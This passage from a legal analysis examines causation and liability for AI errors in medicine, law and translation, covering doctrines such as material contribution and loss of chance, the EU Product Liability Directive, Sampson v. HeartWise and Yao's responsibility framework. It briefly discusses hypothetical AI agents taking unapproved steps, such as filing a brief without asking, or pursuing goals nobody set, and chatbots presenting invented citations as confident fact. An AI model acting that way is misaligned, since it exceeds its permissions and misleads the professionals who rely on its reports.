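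### Readers who never hired the translator

The person who relies on a translation is often not the person who paid for it. A hospital hires the translator and a patient reads the instructions, or a seller supplies a certified translation to a buyer. Without a contract, the reader generally has to show that the translator owed a duty of care. This is fairly easy if a foreseeable mistake causes physical injury. Courts are much more cautious when the reader has lost only money, because a document can reach any number of people.

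A translator who certifies the translation of a contract for a named buyer is in a similar position to the weighers in the American case *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922). A seller hired public weighers to certify the weight of 905 bags of beans and send the buyer a copy of the certificate. The certificate overstated the weight, and the buyer overpaid. New York's highest court let the buyer recover from the weighers because they knew that the buyer's use of the certificate was the whole purpose of the job.

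Nine years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, the same court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on a client's accounts, because it feared claims from an unlimited group of readers. A translator whose work appears on a public website would probably get the same protection. In many states, professionals are now liable for negligence only to the person or small group they meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide.

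Under English law, liability also depends on whether the professional took on responsibility to the reader and whether the reader's reliance was reasonable. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor carelessly told a lender that the borrower was repaying a loan in full, and the lender released its security without looking at its own file. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a careful lender would have checked. The reader of a translation has a better argument, since someone who doesn't know Turkish has no practical way to check a Turkish date.

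Labels also affect reliance. A reader who acts on a page marked "machine translation, not reviewed" will have trouble arguing that trusting it was reasonable, at least where a professional translation was easy to get. A signed certificate gives readers reason to trust a translation, which strengthens a claim against a translator who certified a machine draft without comparing it properly with the source, even though the error was already in the draft.

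### The US rule on machine translation in health care

American health care has a specific requirement for human review. Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), part of the anti-discrimination rules made under the Affordable Care Act, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English;
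- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule applies to health programmes that receive federal funding, including nearly all hospitals, but not to police forces or immigration courts. Discharge instructions about a blood thinner would almost certainly qualify, but a notice about cafeteria hours probably would not.

The translation requirement came into force in July 2024. President Trump revoked an older executive order on language access in March 2025, but that did not repeal the regulation. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down gender-identity provisions in the same rules but left the translation requirement in place. The health department issued major versions of these rules in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so a claimant needs the text that applied on the date of the translation.

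Proving a breach would not automatically win the blood thinner case. Courts may limit or refuse damages in a private lawsuit brought directly under the anti-discrimination rules, so the patient would more likely use the breach as evidence of negligence. She would then have to show that a qualified reviewer would have caught the mistake, which should be easy here because "hold" is standard medical language for stopping a drug and any competent medical translator would know it. If a reviewer had checked the sheet and missed the error, the hospital would have a stronger defense on breach, and the patient would have to show that the review was careless or the reviewer unqualified.

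## Making the case when ordinary proof of causation fails

A claimant can prove that a professional or developer was careless and still lose because she cannot show that the carelessness probably made a difference. The patient in the scan case could lose because she cannot prove that the tool's "normal" result influenced the radiologist, or because she cannot prove that earlier treatment would have prevented her brain damage. Courts and legislators have created several substitutes for but-for proof, but most help with only one of these problems.

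### Material contribution to the harm

The English doctrine of material contribution comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). Mr Wardlaw, a steel worker, developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two kinds of machine. His employer was at fault only for the dust from one kind, the swing grinders, which it should have extracted. As the Law Society of Ireland's *Untangling the threads* explains, the experts could not say which dust was responsible, so he failed the but-for test. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still found the employer liable because the grinders' contribution was more than trivial.

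Under this doctrine the claimant must prove that the breach contributed to the harm, but not how much. *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) is the closest precedent for a missed bleed. Mr Williams had appendicitis, and the hospital took too long to obtain and read his CT scan. *Material contribution* (Hughes and Karmel, 2025) reports that surgery began between 2 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours 15 minutes late. Meanwhile, infection was spreading from the appendix, and it damaged his heart and lungs. The trial judge awarded only $2,000, for the extra suffering before the operation, because Mr Williams had not proved that the delay caused the complications. Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed that decision on causation, and the Privy Council in London agreed.

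Suppose blood pressed on the scan patient's brain for six hours, and a correct report would have led to treatment after two. If neurologists agree that the extra four hours did some of the damage but can't say how much, she has a good argument against the radiologist. But if the bleed did all its damage in the first hour, the delay contributed nothing, so the doctrine cannot help her.

The amount she recovers depends on whether the court can divide the injury. Noise-induced deafness gets worse with more noise, so each employer normally pays for its own share. For an injury that the court can't divide, Mondaq's *Divisible or indivisible injury* quotes Lord Toulson in *Williams* as calling it "trite law" that a contributor is liable in full. English judges disagreed for years about whether material contribution applied to indivisible injuries. The Court of Appeal held in *Holmes v Poeton* (2023)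 that it does. Mr Holmes, who developed Parkinson's disease after working with a toxic solvent, still lost because the evidence did not establish that the solvent had contributed to his illness.

LexisNexis reports that in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) the Court of Appeal told judges to try the but-for test first, and to turn to material contribution only if that test does not settle causation for either side.

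### Applying material contribution to AI

The final version of the UK Legal Statement added a discussion of material contribution that was not in the consultation draft. As quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the Statement sees "no reason in principle" why the doctrine could not apply to AI. It describes a fairly narrow version, in which several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mandagere adds the requirement that the harm would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined conduct. In *Bonnington*, however, one contributing cause was dust for which the employer was not at fault, and in *Williams* one was a natural illness. A patient whose bleed was already doing damage would do better to rely on those cases than on the Statement's description.

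*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) relates the drafters' example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. But if one plant's waste alone would have left the river below the threshold, removing either discharge prevents the harm, so each plant meets the ordinary but-for test. The doctrine becomes necessary if there are three plants and any two would have been enough, because the pollution would then have happened even if any one plant had discharged nothing.

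The same pattern could arise in hospitals. Suppose a triage tool, a scan reader and an AI scribe all wrongly suggest that a patient is at low risk, and any two of those errors would have persuaded the doctor to send her home. Each developer can say that its error made no difference. Material contribution would answer that defence, provided the patient can prove that each error was a breach and that the doctor took all three into account.

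Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both mention that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed the doctrine as a more general principle. They probably mean *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), which concerned whether insurance covered businesses' losses in the Covid-19 pandemic. The judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary, but it would be odd to say none of them caused the crash.

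*Arch* concerned insurance contracts, so its authority in negligence is less certain. In *Davies (Respondent) v Bridgend County Borough Council (Appellant)*, Stephens (2024) quoted *Arch*'s criticism of the but-for test with apparent approval, including the example of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, where either bullet would have killed him. But Mr Davies lost under the ordinary test. Japanese knotweed had spread from the council's land and reduced the value of his house long before the council was at fault, so its later breach did not cause the £4,900 loss. An exception to but-for causation does not help a claimant when the evidence shows that the loss would have happened anyway.

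The doctrine of material contribution rarely helps a patient who has difficulty proving that the tool influenced the radiologist. She must still prove that influence, because an error that did not affect the radiologist's decision contributed nothing to the injury. If the tool did influence the radiologist, its error was a but-for cause and she does not need the doctrine.

### Increased risk and the *Fairchild* exception

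In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientific evidence could not establish whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that each worker needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. Unlike Mr Wardlaw's employer, which had contributed to his disease, an employer in *Fairchild* might only have increased the risk.

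The Legal Statement suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach where nobody can establish what would otherwise have happened. But courts have kept the exception narrow. Clyde & Co (2024) describe a claim by the relatives of a Mrs Kerr, who had a rare abdominal form of mesothelioma. Asbestos was not the only possible cause, and the court refused to extend *Fairchild* to her case.

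In 2026 the High Court also refused to apply it to claims over Covid-19 infections in care homes. The claimants could not link any infection to virus particles for which a defendant was to blame, so they argued that the defendants had materially contributed to the process of infection. According to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, the judge thought that accepting this argument would erase the boundary between contributing to harm and contributing to risk, and so extend *Fairchild* to ordinary disease claims without its limits.

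A claim over the scan looks more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) than *Fairchild*. In *Wilsher*, a premature baby received too much oxygen and lost most of his sight, but the excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes, most of them natural. The Lords refused to infer that the oxygen had caused the injury and ordered a retrial. Misleading software and a radiologist's own oversight are also different kinds of cause, and the obstacle to proof is a lack of evidence about one person's reasoning, not a limit of scientific knowledge. If that evidence is lacking because a log is missing, the judge can already treat the patient's evidence more benevolently, as in *Keefe*.

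Even a successful claimant might not recover in full. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held that a defendant liable under *Fairchild* pays only in proportion to the risk it created. Parliament restored full liability that year, but only for mesothelioma. A&O Shearman note that courts have not applied the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury, so it currently offers little to the client of a lawyer or translator.

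### Loss of chance in medicine

The patient has a different problem if the bleed would probably have disabled her even with prompt treatment. In the earlier example, the missed diagnosis cut her chance of a good recovery from 40% to 10%.

English law does not compensate her for that lost chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a family doctor wrongly told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. The majority worried that compensating for reduced chances would transform medical negligence law and impose large costs on the National Health Service. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it indefensible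 to give a remedy to a patient who loses a 60% chance and none to one who loses a 40% chance.

Massachusetts took the opposite view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A doctor had failed to investigate the complaints of a patient who later died of stomach cancer. The state's highest court held that the lost chance was itself an injury, and approved a calculation with these steps:

1. Work out full damages for the death, in this case $875,000.
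2. Find the chance of survival just before the negligence, which the jury put at 37.5%.
3. Subtract the chance that remained afterwards, here treated as zero.
4. Multiply the difference by the full damages, which gives $328,125.

If full damages in the scan case were $2 million, the same method would give the patient 30% of that, or $600,000. Other states have rejected the doctrine, as Texas did in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993).

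The patient must still prove, to the ordinary standard, that the defendant's negligence reduced her chance. In a claim against the developer, this means she must show, among other things, that the tool influenced the report, and *Matsuyama* does not make that easier to prove.

### Loss of chance in litigation and negotiation

English courts are more generous to people who lose a legal claim through a lawyer's negligence. In *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958), a widow's solicitors missed the deadline for her claim over her husband's death. The Court of Appeal held that she could recover the value of the chance she had lost.

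Suppose a lawyer's AI research tool omits an important precedent, the lawyer fails to check, and the client loses a claim worth £400,000. With the precedent, the claim would have had a 30% chance of success. Under an all-or-nothing rule, such as the usual American case within a case, the client gets nothing because the claim would probably have failed anyway. An English court would award £120,000 (0.3 × £400,000). The client does not always gain from this approach:

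| Chance of success with competent work | All-or-nothing rule | Loss of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | £0 | £120,000 |
| 70% | £400,000 | £280,000 |

The chance must be real and not merely speculative, so an English judge might award nothing for one as small as the 3% in the example based on Joyce Barber's motion for a new trial.

In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal took the same approach to a negotiation. Once the client has proved what they would probably have done, the court values the chance that a third party would have responded favourably. This suits many translation claims. Under English law, the buyer who lost $50,000 because the English contract said "always liable" would have to show that, with an accurate translation, they would probably have tried to negotiate the exceptions away. If there was a 40% chance that the supplier would have agreed, the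 buyer could recover $20,000.

The usual justification for treating patients differently is that an illness's response to treatment is already determined, even if unknown, whereas the outcome of a negotiation or trial depends on choices people have not yet made. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a judge may have been almost certain to reject a claim, and the course of a disease can depend on what doctors choose to do next.

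In theory, a client suing a developer could use *Allied Maples* to value the chance that the lawyer would have acted on a correct output, because the lawyer is a third party to that claim. No English court appears to have considered the argument, and the client would first have to show that the developer owed a duty to protect them from financial loss.

### Inferring carelessness from the event itself

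*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", allows a court to infer carelessness from how an accident happened. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he did not have to explain how it fell. The claimant normally has to show that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. In England the claimant keeps the burden of proof throughout. California goes further and requires the defendant to produce evidence in reply.

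A missed bleed does not easily meet either condition. Careful radiologists and well-made tools both miss some bleeds, so one miss does not imply that anybody was careless. Control is also divided, because the developer designed the software, the hospital configured it and the radiologist wrote the report. Even if a court inferred carelessness, it would not know which of them had been careless.

Invented citations are a much better fit. A lawyer controls what goes into a filing, and six nonexistent cases seldom get into one unless someone failed to check. The inference of negligence is strong against the lawyer but weak against the developer, because a model may invent cases even when its developer built it with reasonable care.

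California's Supreme Court stretched the principle in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not say who had hurt him, so the court required everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious to explain what happened. The scan patient was in a similar position because she saw neither the reading room nor the software. But the staff in *Ybarra* had all cared for the patient and were far better placed than a distant developer to know what had gone wrong.

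### Shifting the burden to the defendants

American courts sometimes go further and make defendants disprove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired in the same direction and a shot hit their companion in the eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired that shot, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't.

The rule in *Summers* helps a patient only if both the radiologist and the tool's developer were careless. She could then argue that either the tool misled the radiologist or the radiologist missed the bleed alone, so one of the two defendants must pay. If the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care and the bleed was hard to see, the second explanation involves no wrongdoing, and the case no longer resembles *Summers*. If the radiologist was careless, the patient can usually win against the radiologist without the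 rule, and would need it mainly to recover from the developer, for example because the radiologist's insurance was too small.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) offers a more promising argument. Doctors at a navy hospital had prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. The federal appeals court reasoned that an overdose is negligent because it makes side effects more likely. When harm of that kind follows, a court can infer that the excess caused it unless the defendant produces contrary evidence. Similarly, hospitals require a human to review machine translations because unreviewed ones contain dangerous mistakes. If a hospital skips the review and a patient is harmed by following a mistranslated instruction about blood thinners, it seems fair to infer that the missing review contributed to the harm.

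The inference is weaker for the scan because radiologists also miss bleeds without defective tools. A defective tool makes a miss more likely, but a court may want evidence of how often radiologists miss bleeds when no defective tool is involved.

Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, if a doctor makes a gross error that is generally capable of causing the patient's type of injury, the court presumes that it did. Signing a radiology report without opening the images might count as a gross error, but overlooking a faint bleed probably would not. The presumption applies against the party providing treatment, so it does not help a patient who sues the AI developer.

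### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) has the most explicit rules for claims against developers. Claimants must still prove a defect and a causal link, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) stresses, but Articles 9 and 10 make both easier to prove.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the material in an accessible form, which matters if it is millions of lines of log data. The developer can also ask for disclosure from the claimant.

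Article 10 lists the situations in which a court must presume part of the claim:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Possible example with the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | It withholds the tool's error rates on similar scans |
| The tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | It lacked the clinical testing that device law requires |
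| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | It attached another patient's result to her scan |
| The tool was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | It routinely missed bleeds near the base of the skull, and hers was there |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the software misread her scan |

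The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The rule in the fourth row could change the result of the patient's claim. Under the ordinary rule, she loses if it is equally likely that the tool misled the radiologist and that the radiologist missed the bleed independently. Under Article 10(3), once she has proved the defect and shown that the harm is typical of it, the developer must prove that the tool made no difference. A court could still decide that a missed bleed is typical of human error too, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on what "typically consistent" means.

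She may have more trouble with the last row, because whether a radiologist relied on the output is a question about a person. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The text says difficulties may arise "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, which leaves room for other kinds, but a developer would argue that courts routinely decide what people were thinking.

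The defect may also be hard to prove, because a tool that misses 2 bleeds in 100 may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, claimants will have additional mandatory rules to cite.

### The December 2026 deadline and the directive's gaps

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so a scan tool that a hospital installed in 2025 generally remains under the 1985 directive. A later software update could bring the tool under the new rules if it amounts to a substantial modification.

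A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a private developer, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private parties. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Her lawyer therefore has to check both the product's date and the country's legislation.

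The directive does not cover professional services. A radiologist's report, a lawyer's advice and a translator's certified text are not products merely because software helped to create them. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

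Chatbot developers may cite *Krone* and argue that a wrong answer about a drug dose is only information, which the new directive's preamble also excludes from the meaning of "product". The better reply is that the newspaper only published the advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated its answer, and the new directive covers faults in software. This reply is even stronger for scan-reading software, whose only purpose is to produce such results.

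The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The client whose £400,000 claim failed and the buyer misled by a translation get nothing under it. The man refused asylum could claim only if he suffered one of the listed kinds of damage and showed that the translation software was defective.

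### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people with claims based on fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, in some cases before a claim began. It would also have created a presumption that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. To rely on this presumption, a claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules, which would have covered financial losses that national law already recognised.

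Even so, the proposal would have done little for most people harmed by an AI error in a professional's work. The presumption connected the defendant's fault to the AI's output, but the claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the radiologist's decision falls between the two. According to the preamble, the proposal was also not meant to cover damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act or omission, where AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission thought AI made causation no harder to prove in such cases. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that, since a professional may not know how much the advice affected the decision.

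### Whether relaxed proof makes defendants pay for harm they did not cause

The main objection to all these substitutes is that some defendants will pay for injuries they did not cause. If a court presumes that a defective tool misled the radiologist, the developer may have to compensate a patient whose radiologist never opened the result. Judges also worry about the number of claims, and CMS reports that the judge in *Rehman* feared a flood of claims based only on risk.

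The ordinary all-or-nothing rule produces the same kind of error. Suppose ten clients each lose a £400,000 claim that had a 70% chance of success. With competent lawyers, about seven would have won, for a total of £2.8 million. The rule awards the ten clients £4 million, so the lawyers pay £1.2 million for losses they did not cause. If each claim had a 30% chance, about three clients would have won a total of £1.2 million, but the rule awards nothing. Awarding each client the value of the lost chance gives the right total in both examples.

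Critics can fairly reply that loss of chance gives every client the wrong amount, since each would have received either £400,000 or nothing. It also requires a credible estimate of the chance. English judges are used to assessing the prospects of a lawsuit, but they may have little evidence of how a rare kind of bleed would have responded to treatment.

Rebuttable presumptions need a different defence, because they give the claimant full damages. Suppose the tool misled the radiologist in half of 100 otherwise identical cases, and nobody can tell which half. The ordinary rule leaves 50 injured patients without compensation from the developer, while a presumption makes the developer pay all 100, including 50 whom its tool did not harm. Both rules decide 50 cases wrongly, and it seems reasonable for the company that sold a defective product to bear the cost of those errors. The developer can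 rebut the presumption with good evidence that the tool mattered in only a third of such cases, so the presumption matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

Presuming a defect is easier to justify than presuming that the radiologist relied on the tool. The developer has the test results and design records that could show its product was sound, but neither it nor the patient was in the reading room. The developer is, however, better able to pay for an experiment on the disputed scan. If it faces many similar claims, it could spread the cost across all of them, while a patient would have to pay out of a single award.

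## Dividing responsibility between the professional, the employer and the AI developer

A patient who proves that a scan tool misled her radiologist has shown that the tool's error was a but-for cause of the flawed report. The developer may concede this but still deny liability. Its main defence is that a qualified doctor looked at the images, exercised independent judgment and signed the report, so the doctor's decision broke the chain of causation between the tool and the injury.

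### When a professional's decision breaks the chain

An intervening act is something another person does after the defendant's breach that contributes to the harm. It ends the defendant's liability only if it is so independent or unexpected that the harm no longer counts as a result of the breach. American courts call such an act a superseding cause.

A second person's ordinary carelessness rarely breaks the chain of causation. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a New York roadworks site, injuring a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but the state's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because it had failed to put up a proper barrier to keep cars out of the site. In the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee injured her knee in a fall for which the bank was responsible,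 and a hospital doctor then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held that the advice did not break the chain, and ordered the hospital to bear 75% of the damages for the amputation and the bank 25%.

This reasoning makes the developer's defence difficult in the scan case. A wrong "normal" result is dangerous mainly because radiologists may trust it, so a radiologist who does trust it has acted predictably. The experiments on automation bias would help the patient show that the developer could have foreseen that trust. Her proof of but-for causation also weakens the defence, because it shows that the tool changed the radiologist's judgment, which was therefore not fully independent.

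The developer's argument that the professional broke the chain of causation is stronger if the professional knew about the error. A lawyer who keeps defending a chatbot's citations after the other side has reported that the cases don't exist is no longer relying on the chatbot. A radiologist who notices a bleed the AI missed but signs a "normal" report to finish the shift has made a separate decision. Using a tool for something the developer expressly ruled out, such as reading children's scans with software built for adults, might also break the chain, unless the developer knew that hospitals often did this.

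Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Legal Statement's view that a developer is generally not liable when a criminal misuses its system, just as a knife maker is not liable for a stabbing, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the developer should have prevented the misuse. Under the Statement, when a system acts autonomously, the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The radiologist's case falls between these two situations. An AI scribe that adds a false allergy to the record before any doctor has reviewed it is closer to the autonomous case.

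### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law, the maker of a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. Many courts apply the same rule to medical devices that only a doctor can order.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses the learned intermediary doctrine using *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). A Texas patient developed a lupus-like illness after taking a drug for Crohn's disease. She had watched the manufacturer's video about the drug at a clinic, and argued that the company should have warned her directly. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the company's duty was to warn her doctors. Her claim also failed on causation, because the doctors already knew of the risk and prescribed the drug anyway.

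A scan tool's developer may seek the same protection, but its warning has to be adequate. A radiologist learns much less from "always review the images" than from "this tool misses one in five bleeds near the base of the skull". The doctrine also applies only to claims about warnings, so it is not a defense to a claim that the developer designed the tool badly.

The defence can fail on either ground if over-reliance was foreseeable. If a developer knows that busy radiologists ignore a general reminder, the reminder may not be an adequate warning. Under American product law, a warning also generally does not replace a safer design that was reasonably available. The patient might argue, for example, that the software should have hidden its result until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion. The developer would reply that this slows the work and that the hospital chose the order of reading,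 which is a reason to put some of the responsibility on the hospital.

A manufacturer can be liable even when a clinician's carelessness contributed to the injury, as in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a physician assistant injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. There was evidence that the assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of pain. The jury still found that the drug's label was inadequate and that no intervening cause had broken the chain of causation. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict, rejecting a challenge based on federal approval of the label rather than on causation.

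### What *Sampson v. HeartWise* decided

Developers defending a claim may cite the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which Justia reproduces. Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to the Isaac Health clinic in August 2015 to find out whether he had inherited the kind of heart defect that killed his father. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a Texas company.

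Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed the ultrasound measurements of Josh's left ventricle as normal, and one of the clinic's doctors had read his ECG as normal. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Josh died. In September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with Josh and, according to his mother, told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart condition present from birth.

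The software applied screening protocols developed at a university, and the opinion does not mention machine learning. But medical AI is commonly used the same way, with a company's software classifying results and a clinic acting on them.

Josh's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

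- The negligence claim against HeartWise failed.
- The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors went back to the trial court, because those defendants had never asked for judgment on them.
- The fraud claim against HeartWise, over its advertising, also went back. The family had looked at its website, and a jury could conclude that this helped persuade Josh to go.
- The fraud claim against the clinic failed, because nothing suggested that Josh would have left if he had not seen the HeartWise sign and brochures in the waiting room.

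The licence helped HeartWise defeat the negligence claim. It gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court used it to divide responsibility between the doctors and HeartWise. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software, and Alicia had not alleged that it failed at either.

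The evidence against HeartWise was also weak. Alicia's own cardiology expert said the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it for Josh, but he added that he was not criticising HeartWise. Alicia argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but neither her complaint nor her experts had said so. Finally, her allegations concerned medical care, which a separate Alabama statute covers, and both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

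HeartWise's licence protected it less than two accounts of the case suggest. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that HeartWise escaped liability because the licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests from the case that contracts may be useful defences. But the court accepted that a material mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it listed accurate protocols among the company's responsibilities. A patient who could prove that a tool wrongly classified her scan would therefore have an argument that Alicia did not make. HeartWise also still faced the wrongful death claim based on fraud.

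The court did not decide whether the doctors' judgment broke the chain of causation. It also did not decide whether the alleged fraud caused Josh's death, because HeartWise had not raised that point in the trial court. Its only substantial reasoning about causation was on whether the advertising had changed Josh's decision to take the tests (reliance). *Sampson* is therefore useful to a developer mainly on duty.

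### Yao's test: who planned the harmful step

Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to who planned the step that caused the harm. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. Yao claims that people often treat an AI system as a partner and check its work less as a result, but does not claim that it is a genuine partner.

| Relationship at the harmful step | Yao's legal comparison | Who is likely to pay |
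|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | A product with a defect or inadequate warning | The developer, if the tool was defective |
| The person sets the goal and the AI chooses how to reach it | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if it allowed a risky step without confirmation; the user may share the blame for having approved it |
| The AI gives advice and the person acts on it | A professional relying on a consultant | Either or both, depending on what the interface disclosed |
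| The AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for personal purposes | The developer, under strict product liability |

The interaction log is the main evidence. A court would check whether it shows an overall goal set by a person and a chain of subgoals or actions connecting that goal to the harmful step. The court would then consider whether the step was within the system's permissions, and whether the system did something high-risk, such as making a legal commitment, without first requesting approval.

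Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent to finish a brief, and the agent files it with the court without asking. Filing was a means to the lawyer's goal, so Yao would compare the agent with a contractor and ask why the developer or deployer had not required confirmation. If the lawyer had instead read the draft and filed it, Yao would treat the AI's text as advice. One incident can include both actions and advice, and Yao would classify each harmful step separately.

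*Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the ChatGPT citations, is Yao's example of advice. The result depends on what the lawyers could see:

- If the interface presented invented cases as though it had retrieved them, without sources, signs of uncertainty or a prompt to check, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation.
- If it labelled the citations as unverified and told users to check a legal database, lawyers who ignored this would bear the main responsibility.

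Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information, in the course of business, to guide someone who justifiably relies on it and loses money. Yao compares the chatbot with a human consultant who presents a guess as a fact. A professional is expected to question a consultant's advice, but can't do so properly if the consultant hides how uncertain it is.

The focus on the interface is sensible, but it probably leads to too lenient a view of the lawyers in *Mata* in the version where the interface hid its uncertainty. Citations are so easy to check that relying on an unchecked one is hard to call justifiable, however confident it looked. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real instead of looking for it in a legal database. The lawyers then stood by the cases after their opponents questioned the citations. Hidden uncertainty should matter more for a radiologist,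 who may have no quick way to check a "normal" result on a scan with a faint bleed.

It is also unclear how much disclosure would be enough. If a line at the bottom of the screen saying "this system can make mistakes" protected the developer, every developer would add one. Yao wants more specific information, such as sources and confidence levels, but accepts that users may get used to these signals or be overwhelmed by them. Nobody has yet tested the framework against how people actually rely on AI or against a set of decided cases.

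Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a design defect, draw inferences against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party. Rule 37(e), on lost electronic evidence, does not go that far, so US federal courts would often need new law, or a finding that the lack of a log was itself a defect, to follow Yao's approach. Even a complete log cannot show whether the AI's advice changed the professional's mind.

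### Whether the test improves on product law

Yao leaves cases of pure tool use to ordinary product law, but the boundary between a tool and advice is hard to find. Yao describes a tool as taking a specific input and returning a bounded output, with the person deciding what to do with it. That description fits the scan reader, which gives one result for one scan, and ChatGPT in *Mata*, which produced text that the lawyers chose to file. Yet Yao classes diagnostic assessments and AI-generated legal authorities as advice.

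Whether a court classifies the tool as a product may not matter much when someone suffers a physical injury. A court applying product law would ask whether the tool's warnings were adequate and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A display that flags doubtful scans could be relevant to both questions. Answering Yao's question about hidden uncertainty would usually require the same evidence and experts.

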